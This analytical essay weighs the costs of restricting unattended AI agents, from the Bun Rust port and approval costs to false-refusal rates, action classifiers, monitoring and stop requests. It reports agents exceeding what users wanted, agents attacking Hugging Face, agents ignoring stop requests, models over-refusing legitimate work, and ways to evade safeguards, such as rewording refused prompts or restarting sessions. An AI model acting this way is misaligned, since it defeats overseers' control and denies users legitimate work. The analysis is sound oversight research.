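The value of a run is the hardest number to estimate. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the best-documented examples, a very large project. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Sumner, its creator, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that were causing crashes. Over 11 days in May, he used about 50 workflows in Claude Code, in which some agents translated code or fixed errors while others looked for mistakes. As many as 64 agents ran at once. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's API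 prices.

Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do the port by hand. He also writes that the team would never have done this, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features for that year. The realistic alternative was to keep fixing the crashes one at a time. The loss from a refusal would therefore have been the port's additional value over that alternative, minus the $165,000. The engineers' salaries and the year of lost work set only an upper limit on that loss, since the team didn't think the port was worth that much.

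The port seems to have had some value. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and runs 2% to 5% faster, and that the port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found signs that it was already using the new version of Bun. However, Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model that Anthropic had not yet released. His estimate of the labour saved therefore comes from an employee of a company that sells AI models as an alternative to that labour.

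It is also unclear how much of the port a restriction would have stopped. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents, and he changed their instructions when they began to overwrite one another's work. But the agents also worked at night, saving 798 changes between 1 and 4 a.m. on May 6. If a blanket refusal had limited them to the hours when he was watching, say twelve a day, the port might have taken about three weeks instead of 11 days, a small delay compared with a year of work. A rule that required him to approve each step would have made the port impractical, because the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at their peak.

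Few projects suit agents as well as this one. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could tell whether each part of the translation worked. A company without such tests would get less from its agents, so it would lose less if they refused.

The team now also runs an automatic testing program, which has fed Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion inputs. The program sends any bug it finds to Claude, which has proposed around 15 repairs for a person to review. If Claude refused to work unattended, the testing program would still run, but the team would have to write those repairs with someone present.

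The gains look smaller across ordinary companies. In the same announcement, Anthropic reports that customers who let Claude Code work without asking them to approve each action submit about 25% more code changes. If the setting caused the whole difference, removing it would reduce the number of changes they submit by a fifth. But these customers may have been more productive to begin with, and the changes they submit are not necessarily useful.

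Extra code changes may also do little to speed up software releases, because people still have to review the code and decide what to release. Suppose AI tripled a company's coding activity but raised its software releases by only a quarter. Losing AI altogether would reduce coding activity by two thirds but releases by only a fifth. The company would lose less if the model refused only autonomous use and some of the gain came from programmers who work alongside it.

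Counting releases can also understate the loss. The Bun port added about a million lines of code but will count as one release. A few large projects may account for much of the value of unattended runs, and many other runs are probably worth little. A company could estimate its own loss better by asking what it would have done without its biggest unattended projects than by counting its runs.

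## What does it cost to put a person back in charge of each run?

A milder restriction would let an agent keep working as long as a person approved what it did. Companies would keep their agents and pay people to supervise them.

There is little data on how much it would cost to put a person back in charge of each run. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they pursue full autonomy, but concedes that evaluations of such systems often ignore the burden on the people. An example with invented numbers can still give a sense of the scale.

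### The bill for approvals

Suppose a large company runs 2,000 agent jobs a day. Each job stops ten times for approval, and a person takes 15 seconds to read and answer each request.

2,000 runs × 10 approvals × 15 seconds = 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours

At $60 an hour, the approvals cost $5,000 a day. The company would need ten or eleven people working eight-hour days, or three or four on duty at all times.

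Supervising each run costs $2.50. For the small firm in the earlier example, that would cut the value of a repair from $48 to $45.50, while paying a programmer to do the repair would cut it to $10. On these figures, approving an agent's work is a much better fallback than doing the work by hand.

Fifteen seconds per approval seems about right. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied 18 actions in a simulated day, averaging about eight seconds per action. The requests were in plain language, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, which is easier to judge than a line of code. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports intervention times of 23.9 and 13.8 seconds for people working alongside agents in a web browser. The company would pay about $2,700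 a day at eight seconds per approval and $8,000 at 24 seconds.

The number of approvals matters more. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Only 720 of them, or 7.2%, reached outside the agent's sandbox, where Codex's ordinary settings would have required a person's approval. If the 2,000 jobs took ten actions each and the same share needed approval, there would be 1,440 requests a day. Reviewing them would take six hours and cost $360. OpenAI warns that the ratio depends on the task and the setup.

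The amount of human review needed also depends on the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

These figures leave out the cost of the interruption. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how people tend to switch to something else while an agent runs, which can fragment their attention, or stay and watch while wondering whether they are wasting time. If a programmer needed an extra minute to get back into her own work after each approval, the daily bill would rise from $5,000 to $25,000. The company could instead hire people only to approve requests, but they would know less about each job.

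### What happens while nobody answers

At night, the delay before someone approves a run can matter more than the time they spend approving it. The programmer with the failed test loses little, though, because she wouldn't have read the repair before nine anyway and can answer the agent's questions in a few minutes when she arrives.

The research agent that could have run twenty experiments overnight would run none, because it would stop before the first to wait for approval. A researcher could check her phone during the night, but if she answered one request an hour, ten approvals would take more than nine hours.

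*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026), which is about agents in financial firms, contains a simple model of this delay. It can be written as:

Average time = L + (1 − p) × W

L is the time the software takes, p is the share of cases that finish without a person, and W is the wait for a person. The paper offers the model as an illustration and does not measure these quantities. If the software takes ten minutes per job, one job in ten needs a person, and the person takes seven hours to answer, the average job takes 52 minutes, even though most finish in ten. Software that worked twice as fast would save five minutes on average, while halving the share of jobs that need a person would save 21.

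A company could also pay someone to approve requests overnight. The large company in the example has enough requests to keep a night shift busy. The small firm has 100 repairs a month, and at ten approvals each, reviewing them would take about four hours in total. If it paid someone $60 an hour to be available for ten hours every night, it would spend $18,000 a month to supervise repairs worth $4,800, so it would let the repairs wait until morning. An approval rule would therefore burden companies with few runs more than companies with thousands, unless the companies with few runs could share reviewers.

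Some current tools would end the job instead of waiting. In Claude Code's "auto mode", an automatic check reviews risky actions in place of a person. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If the run is unattended, Claude Code terminates it, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Under an approval rule, companies would need software that saves a half-finished job and resumes it when someone answers.

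### Do people read what they approve?

Spending the $5,000 improves safety only if the people approving requests notice the dangerous ones. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic concludes that many users click through permission prompts by reflex.

The approval rate is weak evidence for this, because most requests are probably harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in its sample, so a careful person might approve nearly everything too. People can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design.

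Anthropic's better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

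The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

The testers approved 800 commands that auto mode blocked, and blocked only six that it allowed. For a company already using auto mode, adding one of these testers would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

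There are good reasons to doubt that real engineers are this careless. Anthropic sells the product and published the study when it made auto mode the default, so it stood to benefit from poor results for human reviewers. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so they may have clicked yes more readily than engineers whose own databases were at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly because people who click quickly see more prompts and so were more likely to reach 50. Willison, commenting on the study, was convinced that constant confirmation doesn't produce safe behavior, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

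Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that a model graded as seriously harmful and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so people who approve manually may have been doing riskier work.

Anthropic was more cautious in its earlier engineering post. It tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". Many of the 52 cases were in the test because an employee had denied the action, so at least some people do read the prompts.

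Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers. Those who approved each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. But they saw only 18 actions, described in plain language, and seven of those went too far. An engineer may see dozens of harmless commands before a dangerous one, which makes it harder to stay alert.

Yan's study also shows that people sometimes refuse legitimate work. The participants who approved each action let through 94.1% of the actions the task required. If a reviewer wrongly refused 6% of the steps in a real job, and the mistakes were independent, a ten-step run would have a 46% chance of losing at least one step it needed.

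Approvals may also reduce how much people produce. Anthropic found that auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a colleague can review). Reading time alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since a programmer who answered 50 prompts a day at 15 seconds each would spend about 12 minutes on them, less than 3% of an eight-hour day. The rest would have to come from waiting, broken concentration or the kind of customer who chooses auto mode.

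### What happened to review at one company

Most companies already ask people to review code before it is used, so we can learn from their records what happens when agents produce more than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI.

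By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share they approved without a comment stayed at about half.

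The median reviewer still left comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. Based on the shares above, the number with a human comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number without one rose from 61 to 245.

This does not seem to have hurt the company much. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. Both would probably have risen if human review had been catching many serious faults. But He and colleagues point out that these measures can miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI, and its reviewers were reading finished changes, not approving each action.

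Other organizations show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. The review rate for people who run fleets of agents fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use.

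*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The paper attributes the change to habit under a growing workload rather than to learning that the agents deserved more trust, partly because approval rates for human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described becoming less careful, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

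### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the 2025 paper that opposed fully autonomous agents, but given their 2026 argument, they can't easily recommend human supervision instead.

An overseer has to follow an agent's plans, reasoning, tool calls and results, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read them. She must judge each request while trying to finish her own work, so she gets tired and begins to approve by habit.

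Over time, she also loses practice. A programmer who leaves every repair to an agent may eventually struggle to tell a good repair from a bad one. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

Poor supervision could also make the agents worse, because developers can train models on users' approvals. If tired people approve any report that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favor those qualities over accuracy.

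There is better evidence for tiredness than for lost skill. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but they might have recovered after a night's sleep. For long-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, including a study that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with a language model. They did not follow for months people who approve agents' actions, to test whether their judgement declines. The feedback loop through training is a hypothesis.

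They propose six groups of remedies, most of which would add to the wage bill.

| Remedy | Example | Likely effect on cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation | More time per decision |
| Decision design | The agent finishes a unit of work and presents all the changes together | Fewer decisions, but longer ones |
| Behavioral monitoring | The company plants known errors and checks whether the reviewer catches them | Some extra decisions |
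| Training and exercises | The reviewer regularly does the work without AI | Paid hours without any approvals |
| Workload and scheduling | Reviewers take breaks, rotate between tasks and work in shifts | More reviewers |
| Role design | Someone who doesn't benefit from the agent's output approves it | A separate person who knows the work |

Planting errors may be necessary because people can be poor judges of their own attention. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study of 36 people, found that how vigilant people feel can differ from how vigilant they are. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and a company could use the results against its staff.

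### Remove the person or change the job?

Mitchell and colleagues oppose removing human approvers, although a company might reasonably decide to stop paying them if they get tired, lose their skills and catch one dangerous command in seven. They don't think better-behaved models will make human oversight unnecessary any time soon. Bainbridge's argument would apply even more strongly to someone who had stopped supervising altogether.

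Anthropic's experiment is good evidence against one kind of supervision, a long series of prompts that each show a single command. One problem is that these prompts often leave out information the reviewer needs, so even a well-rested reviewer could miss a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31 of them. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information a person needs. For example, reading a list of customers is harmless unless the agent later emails it to a stranger.

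Asking a reviewer to approve every action can also use up the attention they need for the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy is to request approval for only some of the risky actions. This result comes from modeling rather than a study of real reviewers, but the decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with it.

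For the same $5,000, the company in the example could replace the ten 15-second approvals in each run with one careful review of the job's plan, lasting two and a half minutes. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people think about plans. However, an agent may not follow the approved plan, and Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers treat a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent will do.

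Yan also let another group of participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behavior than people who approved each action. They had mostly told the agent to ask them each time, and when it asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went too far.

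The evidence supports removing most routine prompts, but it doesn't show that people are useless as supervisors. It also doesn't show that the remedies work. Mitchell and colleagues don't test them, so a company that adopted all six would be paying for remedies that are plausible but unproven.

### What the money buys

Suppose one in every thousand of the company's 20,000 daily requests is dangerous (another invented number). The cost per dangerous action caught then depends on how closely people pay attention.

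| Catch rate | Source of the rate | Caught per day, out of 20 | Cost per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59.6% | Yan's participants, approving each action | 12 | $420 |
| 17% | Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 3.4 | $1,470 |
| 13.6% | Anthropic's testers, overall | 2.7 | $1,840 |
| 5% | Anthropic's testers, after 50 prompts | 1 | $5,000 |

Each catch costs $1,840, so the approvals pay for themselves only if the average dangerous action would do more damage than that. The damage could range from almost nothing for overwriting a temporary file to far more than $1,840 for deleting a production database. The company would get better value by requiring approval only for actions it can't undo. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, 0.8% looked irreversible. At that rate, the company would have 160 requests a day, and a person could spend two and a half minutes on each for a total of $400. This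 would still miss harm that builds up from steps that each look reversible.

Approvals also slow agents down, even when the person approving doesn't read the requests. A person who spends 15 seconds on each request can answer 240 an hour. If one person had been approving the actions of 1,200 agents, the number that used the message board in the July incident, each agent could have acted about once every five hours. People would have had much more time to notice an attack at that speed. The same delay is the main drawback for a customer who wants a job finished by morning.

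Finally, paying for a supervisor provides someone to hold responsible. Zou and colleagues count this as an advantage of keeping people involved, since the law can more easily assign responsibility to a supervisor than to an agent. That seems fair if she had the time and information to make a real decision, but if she was answering 240 requests an hour, she would be blamed for actions she had barely seen.

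The company that pays for supervision may not be the one that benefits. With supervision in July, OpenAI would have paid people to approve its agents' actions, and Hugging Face would have avoided the attack. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore buy less supervision than is worthwhile overall. If a rule requires approvals, the company will have a reason to make them as quick and cheap as possible.

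## Can a restriction spare ordinary automation?

Most of the jobs a restriction would stop are harmless, so the obvious remedy is to exempt them. The model would still fix software tests and sort insurance claims overnight, and would refuse only the jobs that people worry about.

Exempting ordinary automation would remove most of the cost of a restriction, but the model would have to tell ordinary jobs from dangerous ones, and it often lacks the information to do so. Even a small error rate would block a lot of legitimate work, because legitimate jobs vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Developers can also limit agents in ways that rely less on the model's judgement. These usually cost less, but none of them covers every dangerous use.

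### What a model can tell about its job

An agent running overnight receives its instructions, a list of tools and the result of each action. It can often infer the kind of job from these. For example, a failed test, a folder of code and a request to find the fault suggest software repair. But the agent can't see who sent the instructions or what will happen to its output, and it may not know whether the server it connects to belongs to the customer.

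The customer could label the job with a line such as "this is an approved test pipeline", but someone planning an attack could just as easily write the same line. If honest and dishonest customers are equally likely to include it, the model can't use it to distinguish between them. If developers trained the model to let labelled jobs through, dishonest customers would have the strongest reason to use the label.

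Anthropic faces this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026 with unusually strict safeguards against hacking. Some requests, such as breaking into a system to test its defenses, are routine for security professionals but also useful to criminals. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorization. It can't tell either from the request, so it plans to block the whole category until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts.

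Models also differ in how much weight they give to a claim of authorization. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice prohibiting automated access. OpenAI's GPT-4o withdrew in all five trials, but in only one of five when its instructions added that the owner had authorized the check. Claude Code withdrew in all four of its trials, with or without the claim, because it gave the server's notice more authority than a sentence in its prompt. The samples are tiny, but they suggest why neither behavior is satisfactory. Anyone can falsely claim authorization to a model that accepts the claim as GPT-4o usually did, and a model that ignores it as Claude Code did will refuse even the server's real owner.

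Even a true claim about a job may not show that it is safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were part of a test that OpenAI had approved, so an exemption for approved tests would have covered them.

A model may also judge a job less carefully once it starts acting. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models on harmful instructions for a robot, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests when they only had to write instructions, but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Missing information doesn't explain the whole drop. When the models were given a list of the objects, they refused 172 of 210 requests involving a burner, a toaster or a battery in water if asked for a written plan, but none if they controlled the robot's arms.

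Only 12 of the 214 refusals on a real robot came after the agent had started the task, which suggests that the models check for harm at the start and rarely again. Robots are only loosely comparable to test pipelines, and each task was worded only one way. But a software agent that rarely rechecked for harm could accept a harmless repair job and continue after the job became harmful.

### A small error rate and a million jobs

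Suppose, as an invented example, that customers send a developer 1,000,000 jobs, of which 1,000 are forbidden. The model refuses 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest.

| | Forbidden jobs | Allowed jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Model does the job | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The model makes 900 right refusals and 9,990 wrong ones, or about 11 wrong refusals for each right one. It judges 99% of allowed jobs correctly, but allowed jobs outnumber forbidden ones 999 to 1. To make no more wrong refusals than right ones, the model could refuse only about 0.09% of allowed jobs. If only 100 of the million jobs were forbidden, a model with the original error rates would make 111 wrong refusals for each right one.

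This is still much cheaper than a blanket refusal, which would stop all 999,000 allowed jobs.

The table treats each job as a single decision, but an agent calls the model many times during a job and the model could refuse at any of them. Suppose each call has a 0.5% chance of a false refusal, and one refusal is enough to stop the job. For a job with 40 calls:

Chance that the job stops = 1 − (1 − 0.005)^40 ≈ 18%

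With 200 calls, the chance of at least one false refusal is 63%. For false refusals to stop only 1% of 40-call jobs, the model's false refusal rate would have to be about 0.025% per call.

The formula assumes that refusals are independent, which probably makes 18% too high. A job that involves analysing a virus may trigger refusals at many steps, while a job that sorts invoices may never trigger one. If all the refusals fell on the same few jobs, only 0.5% of jobs would stop. Campbell and colleagues found that refusals clustered in the cyber defense study. When a model refused a request, it also refused 33% of the ten most similar requests, compared with 12% when it answered the request. Clustering lowers the number of stopped jobs, but if a company's work falls into a cluster, its agents may rarely finish, and trying again won't help much.

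### False refusals in practice

The closest evidence on false refusals comes from cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests can also look the same.

In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, the three models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 18.9% of those about responding to an attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of all requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

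The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. Yet these words and claims of authorization predicted refusals poorly, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the overall meaning of the request scored 0.83. The models seem to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, even when the purpose is different. They could refuse ordinary automation for the same reason. For example, an agent that moves a company to a new server copies its database, changes its passwords and deletes the old files, and an attacker might take the same steps.

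Claiming authorization seemed to make refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of those without one. Students may have mentioned their role more often when asking for something sensitive, so Campbell and colleagues rewrote refused requests without the claim. The refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model may accept a request on the second try even if nothing important has changed. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification signals a sensitive request, and that models may have learned to distrust claims of authorization because attackers often make them.

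A student whose request is refused can delete the sentence that triggered the refusal and ask again. An agent usually has standing instructions that describe its role and permissions, so a claim that triggers refusals would be repeated in every call. A customer could build a harness that rewords refused requests until the model accepts one, but the same harness would work equally well for evading the restriction.

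The refusal rates probably don't apply to current models. The researchers also searched the replies for typical phrases and counted vague answers as refusals, so a student may have received some help in exchanges counted as refusals.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. After Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

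Anthropic launched Fable 5 with an even broader block on biology, which sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update two months later cut these handovers by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday medical and educational questions. Professional biology research stayed blocked. Anthropic estimates that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. A developer could also start with a broad restriction on autonomous use and narrow it later, but customers with unusual jobs might wait a long time for an exemption.

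Anthropic reports these improvements as percentage reductions without giving the underlying rate, so they can't replace the invented 1% in the example. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* allows a rough estimate of how much safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. If the safeguards caused the whole gap, they prevented Fable from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it otherwise could have. The loss would probably have been larger if an older model, Opus 4.8, had not taken over when the cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

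In outside tests, the refusal rate depended heavily on the setting. LatchBio, a biology software company, ran Fable 5.1 on a set of biology tasks in two harnesses. The model refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 usually refused more often in Claude Code. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes several organizations that couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused test questions or passed them to the weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%. A company would therefore have to test a restricted model on its own jobs, in its own harness, to find out what it would lose.

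### Verified customers

A developer could instead decide which customers may run agents unattended. It would check each customer's identity and record the approval in the customer's account, so the model wouldn't have to rely on a claim in its instructions.

Anthropic already restricts other dangerous abilities this way, offering Mythos 5.1 only through programs for vetted cyber defenders and life scientists. Customers have to apply and wait, and some can't qualify at all. At launch, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. The small firm in the earlier example, whose repairs are worth $4,800 a month, might fill in a form but wouldn't pay for a security audit.

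The developer also has to build the verification system in advance. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. A restriction on some users thus kept all users from Fable 5 for almost three weeks, until July 1.

Verification identifies the customer but doesn't show what the customer's agents will do. In July, OpenAI was running its own models, and no outside customer could have been better verified. A thief who steals an approved customer's access key also gets that customer's exemption.

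### Limits on time or capability

Under a time limit, the model would do short jobs unattended and refuse long ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports the reasoning behind such a limit. OpenAI found that long-running models have more chances to take unwanted actions because they are persistent. When its staff used one internally, they saw new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

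A one-hour limit would rarely affect interactive users, because in early January only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Unattended runs are probably longer, and an overnight research run would exceed the limit.

The limit would also be easy to evade. A harness could end the agent's session after 50 minutes and start a new agent with the old one's notes, so each agent would appear to have a short job. Agents can also do some kinds of harm in less than an hour, such as deleting a database, which takes seconds.

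A capability limit would let weaker models run unattended, and only the strongest would refuse. This would be much cheaper for most customers than a restriction on all models. In the earlier table, the small firm lost $5 per repair if it switched to a model that fails more often, compared with $38 if it had to pay a programmer.

But weaker models can also do some of the harm. When Anthropic investigated the Amazon researchers' technique, it found that several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic took this as evidence that the technique had not exposed any danger unique to Fable 5. These results also mean that a capability limit set just below Fable 5 would have left those abilities available to unattended agents.

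### A check on each action

Claude Code's auto mode shows how a developer could spare ordinary automation without having the model classify the whole job. Its classifier blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the customer's environment, whether or not anyone is watching. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

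At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of Claude Code sessions since mid-May included at least one denial, according to Anthropic. If each session had forty actions, roughly the typical number in Anthropic's larger study, and the denials were independent, the classifier would have blocked about one action in 380. Anthropic presents the 10% figure as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but it doesn't say how many of the denials were correct. A wrong denial is less disruptive than a refused job, though, because Claude can usually find another way to continue. The classifier uses a little extra computing, which Anthropic no longer charges to most subscribers.

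Auto mode caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a UK safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. These attacks were designed to fool it, so the miss rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

Compounding can make the check more effective. If an attack needs three dangerous actions and the classifier has an 11% chance of missing each one, it would miss all three about once in 750 attempts. But this again assumes that the misses are independent, and a classifier that doesn't recognise one step of an unfamiliar attack may not recognise the next.

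Customers can also avoid the check. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. A joint restriction would have to remove that option, and even then a customer could write its own harness without the classifier.

### Monitoring

A developer could let every job start, then monitor them all and stop any that look dangerous. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a system, which the company expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and available reasoning.

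OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the tasks it covers, although the figure varies a lot between tasks. If the small firm's $2 model fee rose in proportion, a repair would cost 40 cents more, whereas approvals by a person would cost $2.50. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for the extra computing, so OpenAI pays for it.

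Reviewing jobs in several stages also reduces the base-rate problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* says that OpenAI's initial screen accepts some false alarms in order to catch more real risks. In the example of a million jobs, suppose a screen flags the same 10,890 jobs that the model refused. A more careful reviewer then correctly judges 95% of the forbidden jobs and 95% of the allowed ones, confirming 855 forbidden jobs and wrongly confirming about 500 allowed ones. About 63% of the interventions are now right, up from 8%, and the extra review covers only about 1% of all jobs, but 145 forbidden jobs get through instead of 100. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its initial screen for further review, which would include a few of those jobs.

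Under monitoring, an agent can still do harm before staff stop it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour after the system detects a problem. A response that slow would not stop an agent from deleting a database, but it might have been fast enough for the July attack, which lasted days. OpenAI says that the new system detected suspicious behavior in a simulation of that attack.

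Monitoring also requires someone to examine customers' data, which many companies don't allow. For businesses, Anthropic plans a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud systems and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. This protects privacy, but a customer that wants to break the rule would be reviewing itself.

### Asking an agent to stop

A time limit or a monitoring alert is useful only if the agent stops. Munirathinam tested whether agents obey a written request to stop partway through a harmless task. Agents based on six models received the request in a tool's output and stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in all 20 runs, while none of the other models stopped in more than five of 20. When the software running the agents checked for the same request and ended the loop itself, all 120 runs stopped.

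The agents sometimes noticed the request and kept working. In an earlier experiment, two OpenAI models never stopped in 40 runs. When the request arrived as a message in the conversation, they mentioned it every time but finished the job first.

Munirathinam invented the signal, so the developers had not trained their models to obey it. A model with a built-in refusal might do better. Munirathinam also notes that the harness's perfect score follows from its design, since a harness that ends the loop leaves the model no chance to continue. Still, a developer that wants to enforce a time limit has good reason to put it in software outside the model.

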